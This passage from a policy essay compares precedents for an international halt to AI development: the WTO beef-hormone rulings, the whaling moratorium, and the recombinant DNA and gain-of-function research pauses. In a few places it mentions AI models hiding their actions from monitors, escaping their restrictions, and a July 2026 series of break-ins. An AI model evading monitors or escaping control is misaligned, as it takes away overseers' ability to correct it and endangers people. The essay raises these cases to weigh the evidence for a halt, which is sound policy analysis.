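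The panel in the second round presumed that the evidence was sufficient because JECFA had managed to assess the hormones, and it required a "critical mass" of new findings before it would accept that the evidence was insufficient. The Appellate Body considered that too inflexible, because new research can raise serious doubts about an old assessment without overturning a whole field.

A provisional measure still needs some evidence that a risk may exist (paragraph 678). If no pertinent information points to a risk, a government may not act even temporarily (paragraph 681). A government that does act must be able to identify what evidence is missing and say how it intends to get it. It must make its best efforts but need not guarantee results, since nobody can promise what research will show (paragraph 679). The judges described the insufficiency of evidence as a "transitory" state. In an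 emergency, they would judge the government's efforts in light of the circumstances (paragraph 680).

### How far judges may question the science

The panel in the second round found against both parts of the new ban. The EC complained that the panel had decided for itself which science was correct, and the Appellate Body largely agreed.

The 1998 report had already barred panels from redoing a government's investigation from the beginning or simply accepting whatever the government says (paragraph 117). In 2008 the judges turned this into steps (paragraphs 590 and 591). A panel should first identify the science behind a restriction and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. The science can be a minority view, but it must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate by the standards of the field. The panel should then ask whether the government's reasoning is objective and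 coherent and whether the results justify the restriction, but not whether the assessment is correct.

This panel had instead consulted six scientists and compared their opinions with the EC's conclusions. When the scientists disagreed, it sometimes followed the majority and sometimes chose the view it found most specific and best argued. It also relied on statements by three of them that treated beef posed no appreciable risk of cancer. The Appellate Body said that deciding whether there was such a risk was not the panel's task, "much less that of the experts" (paragraph 614).

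One of the six, Vincent Cogliano, told the panel that the two sides were interpreting the same evidence through different assumptions. The EC believed that no dose of oestradiol was low enough to be safe, while the United States and Canada believed that a safe dose existed and that the residues in beef were below it. Cogliano said the evidence had demonstrated neither claim (paragraph 603). The dispute over whether an AI system would give some survivable warning before it became uncontrollable has the same structure. A tribunal that counted the experts on each side would only be measuring how many people hold each assumption.

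Another of the six, Joseph Guttenplan, thought that the EC had thoroughly identified how oestradiol in beef might harm people, although the evidence that it did so was weak (paragraph 612). The panel summarised this testimony but did not discuss it further. Because the EC was entitled to rely on minority views, the panel should have explained why Guttenplan's opinion did not help the EC's case (paragraph 613).

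Judges have good reason to be this restrained. Three trade specialists will not resolve a controversy about cancer, and their ruling would deserve little trust if they pretended to. But if judges check only whether the science is respectable and the reasoning coherent, two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same hormone and both pass. That is tolerable when each government regulates its own food, whereas a worldwide halt to AI would apply one government's respectable minority view to everybody.

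### Experts who had to judge their own work

The EC also objected to two of the panel's scientists, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, who had both served on JECFA for years. Boisseau was a member when it assessed all six hormones, and Boobis when it assessed four of them. Boisseau had also chaired the 1999 session that reassessed the three natural hormones, and Boobis was one of the two people responsible for its report.

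The EC argued in its new risk assessment that JECFA's approach had serious limitations and that much of its data was outdated. The panel nevertheless asked Boisseau and Boobis to evaluate the EC's assessment, and relied extensively on their answers. Of the panel's 62 written questions, Boisseau answered 59 and Boobis 45, while none of the other four experts answered more than 31. Boisseau repeatedly judged the EC's conclusions against JECFA's.

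The panel trusted the two experts because they were leading specialists who understood JECFA's work, the committee made its decisions jointly, and scientists are used to reviewing research that contradicts their own. The Appellate Body accepted that both men were highly qualified, and it expected experts to hold strong views about their subject. But it held that someone who helped write an assessment is naturally inclined to defend it, so consulting the two men about a direct challenge to their own work was unfair to the EC and compromised the panel's independence (paragraphs 469 to 481).

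The test for disqualifying an expert is whether the facts are likely to affect the expert's independence or give rise to "justifiable doubts" about it. The EC objected that Boobis had received research funding from the pharmaceutical industry, but the judges rejected this objection because the EC had no evidence linking those companies to the hormones or to veterinary drugs (paragraph 455).

This will be hard to apply to AI. Even in the beef dispute, the panel found only six available experts with extensive risk analysis experience, and at least one party objected to each of them. The Appellate Body sympathised but held that the panel still had to be fair despite the practical difficulty (paragraph 480). Many of the people who best understand advanced AI work for the companies building it, and many others have publicly called for that work to stop. Under the hormones rule, an opinion about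 the danger would not disqualify either group. But if a halting body based an order on the International AI Safety Report, its chair, Yoshua Bengio, should not advise the tribunal hearing a challenge to the order. Similarly, METR should not be the neutral expert in a dispute about its own findings, and a company's paid evaluator should not be the neutral expert in a dispute about that company's models.

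### A ruling without a winner

The Appellate Body issued its report on 16 October 2008. The Cattle Site, a trade publication, reported in *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008) that it was the body's longest decision to date, and that the EU strongly welcomed the reversal of the panel's findings against the new ban. But the judges did not declare the ban lawful. They made no finding on oestradiol because the panel had made so many mistakes and the parties disagreed about so many facts (paragraph 620). They also left open whether the provisional ban on the other five hormones met the conditions of Article 5.7.

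The sanctions also survived. According to InforMEA's *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* (2008), nobody had established that the EC had removed the measure it lost over in 1998, so the EC had not shown that continued retaliation was a violation. The Appellate Body told the parties to bring another case to settle whether the new ban complied.

They negotiated instead, and no tribunal decided whether the 17 studies were good enough. Under a May 2009 memorandum, Europe kept its ban but opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle, initially 20,000 tonnes a year and later 45,000. The United States agreed to phase out its sanctions. Canada reached a similar settlement in 2011.

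The settlement also removed the pressure to review the provisional ban, because the governments most likely to demand a review had little reason to once the Americans had their quota. Europe still prohibits all six hormones, more than twenty years after it adopted a measure meant to last only while it sought better information. The WTO agreement contains a duty to review, but a panel can enforce it only after someone complains. A halting body's duty to review would be just as weak if the only parties able to enforce it could be bought off or had come to benefit from the halt.

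### What the rulings would mean for a halt to AI

Under the hormones rulings, a body could impose a halt even if most researchers agreed with Yann LeCun that the danger is close to zero. It could rely on the scientists who are worried, provided they were qualified and had done rigorous work on that particular danger.

That proviso excludes much of the best-known evidence. A researcher's survey estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction is, like Lucier's one in a million, an informed judgement that a qualified person did not derive from a study of the thing at issue. Collecting thousands of such estimates doesn't turn them into a risk assessment. General arguments such as instrumental convergence are more like the cancer monographs. They show that a type of danger may exist without examining the systems that a halt would stop.

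An assessment that met the standard would have to look at particular kinds of AI system. It might test whether models above a certain capability level hide their actions from their monitors, examine cases in which models escaped their restrictions, and explain why larger training runs would make this worse. METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-ins is a good example of the specificity required. But the restriction must also have a rational relationship to the findings. METR's findings could easily support an order to stop running cyberattack tests without better containment, but they would give much weaker support to a twenty-year ban on all large training runs.

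A fair objection is that this standard is impossible to meet for extinction. Scientists can measure hormones in beef and feed them to mice, but nobody can run a trial of a superintelligent system to see how many people it kills. Demanding evidence about the exact system that causes the harm would lead back to the evidence dilemma.

Article 5.7 offers a partial answer. A halting body could adopt a provisional measure by arguing that scientists do not yet know enough to assess the danger. It would have to identify a specific gap in knowledge, because disagreement alone, such as that between Roman Yampolskiy and LeCun, does not make evidence insufficient. It might say that no reliable test can reveal whether a model is concealing its abilities, and that nobody can assess the danger of the next generation without one. It would also need some positive evidence of danger, and the July break-ins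 are an obvious candidate.

It would then have to fund work on the missing test and reconsider the halt within a reasonable time. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would have difficulty meeting these conditions, because it treats the danger as established and has no end date. A six-month halt with a funded research programme would fit the rule much better, as would a renewal if the research had progressed but was unfinished. The rule would not cover a case in which years of honest effort produced nothing. The Appellate Body expected the lack of sufficient evidence to be temporary, but for superintelligence it may not be.

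The hormones case is a weaker guide to a worldwide halt than to a national one. The EC was deciding what Europeans could eat, and Americans went on eating treated beef. The Appellate Body tied its standard of review to the balance between the powers governments had given the WTO and those they had kept (paragraph 115 of the 1998 WTO report). A government deserves deference partly because it is protecting its own people and will answer to them if it is wrong. A global halting body would override national governments, so it has a weaker claim to deference and should expect closer scrutiny of its evidence.

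A ban in one place also leaves people elsewhere as a comparison group. If hormones in beef caused a noticeable amount of cancer, researchers could in principle have found higher rates among people who ate treated meat, although Guttenplan pointed out that almost nobody had done the necessary studies. A worldwide halt to AI would remove that source of evidence. But the harm from hormones would have fallen mainly on people whose governments allowed treated beef, while an uncontrollable AI system built in one country could kill people everywhere. This is the best argument for going further than the EC did, and the judges in the hormones case never had to consider it.

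Mistakes in the beef case also did fairly limited damage. A wrongful ban cost exporters more than $120 million a year, and the EC could keep its ban by accepting sanctions. Someone who thought the tribunal had misjudged the science could wait for the next round. The first round took about two years from complaint to appeal ruling, and the second almost four. In that time an AI company would have trained several new generations of models, or lost its lead to a competitor that the halt did not bind. A tribunal for AI would need to rule within weeks, with the experts and the procedures for checking their independence already in place.

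The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which leaves the panel's report without legal force. Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them. If an AI treaty relied on a court to review halts, a country that wanted a halt to continue could likewise block the appointment of judges, unless the treaty provided that a halt expires when no one can review it.

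## The whaling moratorium of 1982

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is a body of governments that regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty. In July 1982 its members voted to cut the catch limit for every commercially hunted whale stock to zero, although their scientific advisers had not recommended it. The halt began with the 1985/86 season. The members promised to reconsider it by 1990, and it is still in force. This case is much closer to what supporters of an AI halt want than Europe's hormone ban, which covered a single market, because a global body stopped an industry on disputed evidence.

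### The vote

Under the *1946 Whaling Convention*, each member government has one vote. A simple majority settles most questions, but changing the Schedule, the annex that contains the binding rules on whaling, takes three-quarters of those voting, and abstentions don't count.

For most of the 1970s that majority was out of reach, because the Commission had about 20 members and eight to ten of them followed Japan in defending whaling. Another 18 countries joined between 1980 and 1982, and the vast majority sympathised with the opponents of whaling, according to a congressional staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). On 23 July 1982, at Brighton, England, 25 governments voted for the halt, 7 voted against it (Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union) and 5 abstained. The proposal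 needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, and it would have failed if two of the abstainers had voted no.

Supporters of the moratorium made concessions to win their majority. The Seychelles, which made the proposal, delayed the halt by three years so that the industry could wind down. Opponents of whaling also agreed to abstain while the whaling countries reversed most of the cuts that a preliminary vote had made to the 1983 catch limits. This raised the limits by about 6,000 whales, to only about 2,000 below the existing total of some 14,000.

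Peru benefited from this. Most of the Commission's scientists thought that earlier estimates of its Bryde's whales had been two to six times too high, and recommended a catch of zero. The Commission gave Peru a catch of 165, with the United States and 16 other governments abstaining. That may have been sensible bargaining, since the halt would save far more whales later. But in the same week, governments that had cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to stop all whaling ignored it for a stock their scientists were especially worried about.

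### What the scientists had advised

The Commission's Scientific Committee had considered a general halt ten years earlier, after a United Nations conference called for one. *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (Goodman, 2017) reports that the committee's members agreed by consensus that science could not justify a blanket moratorium. Goodman has served on Japan's delegation since 1998 and criticizes the halt, but the staff report supports the further claim that the committee did not recommend one in 1982 either.

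The committee gave separate advice for each whale stock. It suggested a catch of 78 to 103 for the fin whales off Spain, Portugal and the British Isles. It offered three different limits for the fin whales between East Greenland and Iceland, and could not agree on any limit for the sperm whales of the western North Pacific. Norway's commissioner told the meeting that adopting a halt without a recommendation from the committee would be an "abdication of any scientific responsibility". Switzerland abstained partly because it thought the halt did not meet the treaty's requirement that changes to the Schedule be "based on scientific findings".

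Supporters could reasonably reply that some of the population estimates came from how many whales a ship caught for a given effort, a measure that tends to hide a decline. The Seychelles' commissioner also pointed out that some countries had withheld data from the scientists or falsified it. If governments could not tell which figures had been falsified, they had some reason to distrust all of them. This suspicion proved well founded. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) recorded that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

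Uncertainty was still a better argument for stopping some hunts than for stopping all of them. The moratorium covered the minke whales of the Southern Hemisphere. Estimates of their number varied widely, but the Seychelles' delegate said at the same meeting that it was "quite clear" they were in no danger of extinction.

Ethical concerns also motivated the moratorium. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate called the humane aspect "the overriding concern". The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners’ meeting* (2002) attributes the decision to both scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling".

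### A review with no end date

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* reproduces paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, which imposes the halt. The paragraph sets commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero for the 1986 coastal season, the 1985/86 open-sea season "and thereafter". The Commission must keep the provision under review on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it was to carry out a comprehensive assessment of the halt's effects on whale stocks and consider changing the provision and setting other catch limits.

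So the members had to reconsider the halt, but they did not have to end it, whatever the assessment found. Any catch limit above zero would require a new change to the Schedule, which needed three-quarters of the vote. The Netherlands had offered an amendment limiting the halt to ten years, but withdrew it before the vote.

Under the moratorium, whalers would need to win a 75% majority vote for each stock, so a quarter of the governments plus one could block them regardless of the evidence. The American staff report describes this as transferring the burden of proof to the whalers, but a burden of proof can be met with enough evidence.

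The scientists finished their work, but not until after 1990. They spent more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a method of setting catch limits that accounts for how poor the data are. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* explains that the procedure would forbid hunting any population below 54% of its pre-hunting level and would set quotas that let populations climb above 70%. The committee of about a hundred scientists, which had argued over the method for years, backed it unanimously.

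At its 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the method. The chair of its scientific committee, the British whale expert Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. He said the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political", and asked what the point was of having a scientific committee if governments treated its unanimous advice with contempt. Adopting the method would not have ended the halt, since governments still had to settle how to inspect whaling ships and whether people could kill whales humanely.

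A year later the Commission accepted the method as the main scientific part of a wider Revised Management Scheme. Its resolution barred anyone from using the method until the whole scheme, including inspectors, observers and safeguards against false reporting, was in the Schedule. In 2001 negotiators were still arguing about how many international observers to require, how to track ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, how to check the origin of whale meat on sale, and who would pay.

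The members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) never agreed. *IWC stands by whaling ban* (The Japan Times, 2000) reported that a Japanese delegate had accused the United States, Britain and New Zealand of deliberately delaying the talks. A broader compromise failed in 2010. According to the IWC (2010), the main difficulties were catch limits and international trade.

Governments also restricted what the scientists could work on. In 1997 the Commission instructed the committee not to consider Southern Hemisphere minke whales when applying the new method unless told to do so. Goodman reports that the instruction was still in effect twenty years later. The Seychelles had thought these whales safe from extinction, so they were among the most likely to receive a catch limit above zero. Whatever the motive, a body that can stop its scientists from calculating whether the condition for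 ending a halt has been met can prolong the halt without rejecting their answer.

### Two defences of the continuing halt

One defence of the moratorium is that the danger never went away, because a safe catch limit doesn't protect whales if whalers exceed it. The Soviet deception makes this a serious argument. Hammond's method could allow for uncertain whale counts, but it depended on governments enforcing the limits. *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter in The Independent replying to Hammond, adds that nobody outside the committee had yet established what its computer simulations were supposed to show.

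The other defence is that killing whales for profit is wrong, however many there are. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states that Britain opposes all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal communities. A government may hold that view and vote on it, but it then has no reason ever to be satisfied with an inspection scheme. Several such governments were helping to design the scheme that had to exist before whaling could resume. Their concerns about cheating may have been sincere, but meeting them would not have changed their vote.

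Critics say that an ethical justification replaced the scientific one without a new mandate. The treaty gives them some support, because changes to the Schedule must provide for the "optimum utilization" of whales as well as their conservation, and must be based on scientific findings. A country that joined on those terms did not agree to a permanent ban on moral grounds. Defenders usually reply that the Commission is made up of its members, who can decide for themselves what they value. The letter to The Independent asks whether Hammond expected "a minority of nations intent on whaling" to dominate instead.

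Neither side is likely to win this argument on the wording, because the treaty requires scientific findings only for changes. Setting the catch limits at zero needed such findings, but members can vote against lifting the halt for any reason. The critics are still right about legitimacy, because a majority that wanted to protect whales for their own sake could have proposed a new treaty and sought consent to it instead of relying on a voting rule.

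### Objections, research permits and departures

The treaty lets a government escape a new rule by objecting within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. The International Whaling Commission's notes show that the objections of Norway and Russia still stand, so paragraph 10(e) does not bind either country. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and has ignored repeated resolutions calling on it to stop. Iceland had not objected in time. It left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a retroactive objection and resumed whaling in 2006, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018).

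Countries that objected risked American sanctions. Under American law, a country that undermined the Commission's rules would automatically lose at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters. Japan reached a deal with Washington and withdrew its objection in stages from 1987. It then relied on another exception, which lets each government issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research.

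Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic research whaling programme at the International Court of Justice in 2010, and the court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. This test is objective, so a government's sincere belief that it is doing research is not enough. The judges declined to settle questions of scientific or whaling policy. Like the Appellate Body in the hormones case, they examined whether the reasoning was coherent without deciding whose science was right.

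Japan's programme failed that test on its details. It aimed to take about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year, but Japan had not adequately explained those numbers or seriously studied whether methods that spared the whales would work. Its catches fell far short of the targets and included no humpbacks, yet Japan left the research objectives unchanged. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced little published science.

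The same questions would apply to a halt to AI that exempted safety research, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would. A tribunal could ask why a laboratory needed such a large model, whether a smaller one would answer the research question, and what the researchers had published. It would have to rule faster than the court did in the whaling case, which took almost four years.

Japan ended the programme but started a smaller one in 2015, and withdrew its consent to the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about living marine resources. In 2018 the Commission rejected a proposal to set catch limits for certain species. Japan left the Commission the following year and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

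### Whales after forty years

*End Commercial Whaling* (2024), from the anti-whaling campaign group EIA, counts more than 44,000 whales killed since 1986 under these exceptions or outside the Commission. The average is a little under 1,200 a year, about a twelfth of the 14,000 that the Commission allowed in 1982. The industry might have shrunk anyway, but the moratorium seems to have stopped most of the hunting despite its large legal gaps.

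The moratorium's effect on whale numbers is harder to establish. Scientists advising the International Whaling Commission estimated that there were about 97,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere in 2015, roughly 70% of the level before whaling. But the Commission had banned commercial hunting of those humpbacks in 1963, so their recovery is better evidence for protecting a depleted species than for the blanket halt of 1982. Their numbers are also now well above the 54% floor in the method that the Commission accepted but never used.

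The halt survived its latest challenge in October 2026. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that a resolution opening a path back to commercial whaling was dropped on the last day of a meeting in Hobart, Australia. The resolution's main sponsor was Antigua and Barbuda, which had voted for the halt in 1982 on humane grounds. Williams (2026), in *Iceland towards ban on whaling*, reports that Iceland's government, by contrast, plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban commercial whaling permanently.

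### Lifting a halt to AI, and opting out of one

The whaling moratorium has lasted partly because those who want to end it must win a three-quarters majority. In 2005, members voted 29 to 23 against a proposal to end it, CBS News reported. The next year they voted 33 to 32 for a declaration calling it "no longer necessary", as Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* recounts. The declaration needed only a simple majority, but it could not change catch limits, so the moratorium continued. If all 89 current members voted, 23 could keep it in place.

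If the halt had instead expired every few years unless three-quarters of voting governments renewed it, it would have ended in 2005, when the 29 governments that defended it were only 56% of those voting. Even in 2024, when members backed the moratorium by 37 to 12, support barely reached three-quarters, and a vote against from Japan would have lowered it to 74%. Governments might vote differently if the result were binding, but the same opinions can produce a permanent halt or none, depending on whether the halt continues or expires by default.

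People who fear extinction from AI may think the whaling rule is the right one, because nobody can reverse a fatal training run. If so, they should present that rule to governments before those governments join, because a country that accepts a temporary halt has not consented to one that a quarter of the members can continue for any reason. A body that promises a temporary halt could set a test in advance and let the halt lapse once its scientists agreed that developers had passed, unless governments voted to renew it. It would also need to set the inspection rules in advance, or opponents of lifting the halt could keep adding to them.

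The right to object would be harder to copy in a halt to AI. It meant that no government was bound without its consent, and it probably kept several governments in the Commission that would otherwise have left. Objections also did limited harm, because Norwegian whalers kill some whales but the halt still protects the rest. If one laboratory could build an AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone, a halt that covered every other laboratory would only delay the catastrophe. Opt-outs for countries without large data centres would do little harm at first, but companies could move there. A halt meant to prevent extinction would therefore have to bind even governments that reject the evidence for it.

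## The pauses in recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Some precautionary halts end, unlike the whaling moratorium. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues worldwide to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, and seven months later scientists agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safety rules. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu viruses and coronaviruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it allowed funding again. In both cases, experts disagreed about a danger that nobody had measured.

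### The letter of July 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. By 1973 they could put it into a bacterium, which copied the new genes each time it divided. They mostly used *E. coli*, which Invention and Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes as easy to grow and perhaps the best-understood species in the world. But strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease.

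The National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to lead a committee on the hazards of recombinant DNA. The committee published a one-page letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method. The group feared that bacteria carrying new genes could spread among people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects, perhaps including more cancer. They had hardly any data, and wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

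The letter asked scientists to defer two types of experiment but allowed other gene splicing to continue. The first type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The signatories were also uneasy about putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because it often contains sequences found in tumour viruses, but they asked only that scientists weigh such plans carefully.

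Berg's letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up a committee that would write guidelines and oversee experiments to measure the hazards. An international meeting was to reconsider the pause early in 1975.

Many scientists protested the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that it was "universally observed". Observers could know this only about laboratories that worked openly. The Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme at about this time, and the voluntary pause had no inspectors who could have found it.

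### Matching the containment to the risk

About 150 scientists from around the world met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with some lawyers and journalists. They disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA experiments were, but they agreed that the higher an experiment's estimated risk, the stronger its containment had to be. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out this rule.

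| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, usually bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
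| High | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

Scientists were still not supposed to copy DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copy DNA containing toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The most original safeguard was to use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. Conference participants expected such strains to make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude", though nobody had finished building them. Scientists would have to test the strains rigorously before relying on them.

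The scheme let people who disagreed about the danger agree on what to do next. A scientist who thought the danger imaginary could still wear gloves and do the experiment, and a more worried colleague could accept this because the rules started out strict. Berg and colleagues called the risk categories "interim assignments" that might be raised or lowered with experience, and wanted annual meetings to reassess them.

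In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that turned the scheme into four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with further requirements to use weakened bacteria. The guidelines also banned several types of experiment. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants, so the voluntary pause had become a set of enforceable rules. But these rules did not bind private companies that took no NIH money.

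### The evidence that relaxed the rules

The Asilomar statement acknowledged that scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived outdoors, even less about whether new genes would help or hinder them, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect animals. Berg and colleagues added that molecular biologists did not usually do the necessary experiments, so specialists in infection and microbial ecology would have to help.

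Much of the early evidence on the risks of recombinant DNA concerned K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Researchers fed it to volunteers and found that it normally disappeared from the gut within days. In June 1977 infection specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a bacterium that caused epidemics. Their conclusion was narrower than people sometimes assumed, because they were less sure whether the new genes could pass from K-12 into hardier gut bacteria.

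NIH scientists led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the most direct test. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* inside a maximum-containment laboratory. If bacteria could spread a virus this way, mice should have been among the easiest animals to infect, but mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. Some purified forms of the spliced DNA could infect mice by injection, though far less readily than the virus itself. The team published the results in 1979, nearly five years after Berg called for such experiments in his letter.

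NIH loosened the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and then several more times. By the early 1980s, the guidelines exempted most experiments with K-12. The research had caused no known outbreak, but this was weaker evidence of safety than the mouse experiment, because laboratories had been doing the riskiest work under containment or not at all, and cancers can take decades to appear.

The pause produced little of this evidence. In seven months, scientists held a conference, designed safeguards and started work on weaker bacteria. They ran most of the tests later, while containment allowed ordinary research to continue. If they had insisted on finishing the tests before resuming research, the pause might have lasted five years.

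### Scientists as judges of their own field

The obvious objection is that the people who set the rules wanted to do the experiments. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, during the pause. NIH then wrote the guidelines for research it also funded. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private.

The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. They left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and hardly discussed who would own the technology or profit from it. This helped 150 people reach an agreement in under a week. But the public had reason to care about more than infection in laboratory workers, and a conference of molecular biologists had no special claim to decide which questions came first.

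When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and in July the city council voted for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it later extended. The council also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a businessman, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. After hearing from scientists on both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with additional safeguards, such as checking whether the bacteria survived in laboratory workers. The council made these recommendations law the following month.

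Defenders of the scientists reply that only specialists could have acted in time. In early 1974 hardly anyone else knew which experiments laboratories were about to try. Berg's group met in April and published its letter in July. Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The signatories also understood the work well enough to stop only the parts that worried them, and they were giving up experiments of their own.

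This is a good defence of the pause but a weaker one of the decision to resume. Stopping was urgent and mostly burdened the scientists themselves, while restarting exposed other people to whatever risk remained. By February 1975 there was time to consult those people. The Cambridge board took about five months and reached a conclusion close to NIH's, which suggests that lay review need not be slow or hostile to science, although the board had the NIH guidelines to start from. NIH eventually conceded part of the point by requiring outside members on local safety committees from the end of 1978 and adding more non-scientists to its national committee.

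### The gain-of-function pause of 2014

The gain-of-function research that worries people changes a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes more severe disease. The aim is usually to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, or to prepare vaccines and drugs. The controversy began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, flu researchers then voluntarily stopped this work until January 2013. They had announced a pause of 60 days.

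In 2014, a series of accidents at US government laboratories, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to live anthrax, revived the argument. That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. Studies of naturally occurring viruses could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect. Agencies could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH stopped around twenty projects at first and later let about half of them continue.

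The government commissioned a study from the company Gryphon Scientific and asked a scientific advisory board to recommend a policy. Gryphon compared the risks of modified viruses with those of natural ones and found that only a small part of gain-of-function research substantially raised the danger of a pandemic. It could not estimate with much confidence how likely such a pandemic was, because laboratories had collected too little data on accidents and human error. In May 2016, the board proposed extra review for those experiments that substantially raised the danger.

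The health department adopted a review procedure on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Under the procedure, a panel of officials would examine proposals for research likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science. This pause lasted 38 months, more than five times as long as the one in 1974, even though it concerned a narrow question and a study was funded to address it.

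The rules on recombinant DNA loosened because experiments had resolved some of the main fears, but the gain-of-function pause ended because officials had agreed on a procedure, even though the accident data that Gryphon lacked were still missing. When Covid-19 led people to ask whether a laboratory had caused a pandemic, the dispute resumed with much the same gaps in the evidence.

### The restrictions of 2025 and 2026

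A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he warned that unrestricted gain-of-function research could cause "widespread mortality" and accused the previous administration of insufficient oversight. He also suspended federal funding for such work in the meantime.

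Experts who spoke to Science at the time mostly objected to the wording. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that several thought it vague enough to stop fairly safe studies with large potential benefits. According to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, NIH went on to suspend more than 40 awards, including at least 22 for tuberculosis projects, and flag another 172. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute had tried to narrow the list. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called this assessment inappropriate and said its deputy director had ordered the staff to submit every project that might qualify.

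Halting research before deciding which projects are too dangerous can be sensible if the decisions come quickly. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project might produce such an outcome, an agency can fund it only if a new review body recommends it, with a decision normally due within 90 days. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

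NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the suspension ends when agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. Its end does not depend on any finding about danger or safety. The deadline for the review body was 18 October, and NIH gives 17 November as the deadline for the guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still described the flagged research as paused eighteen months after the order.

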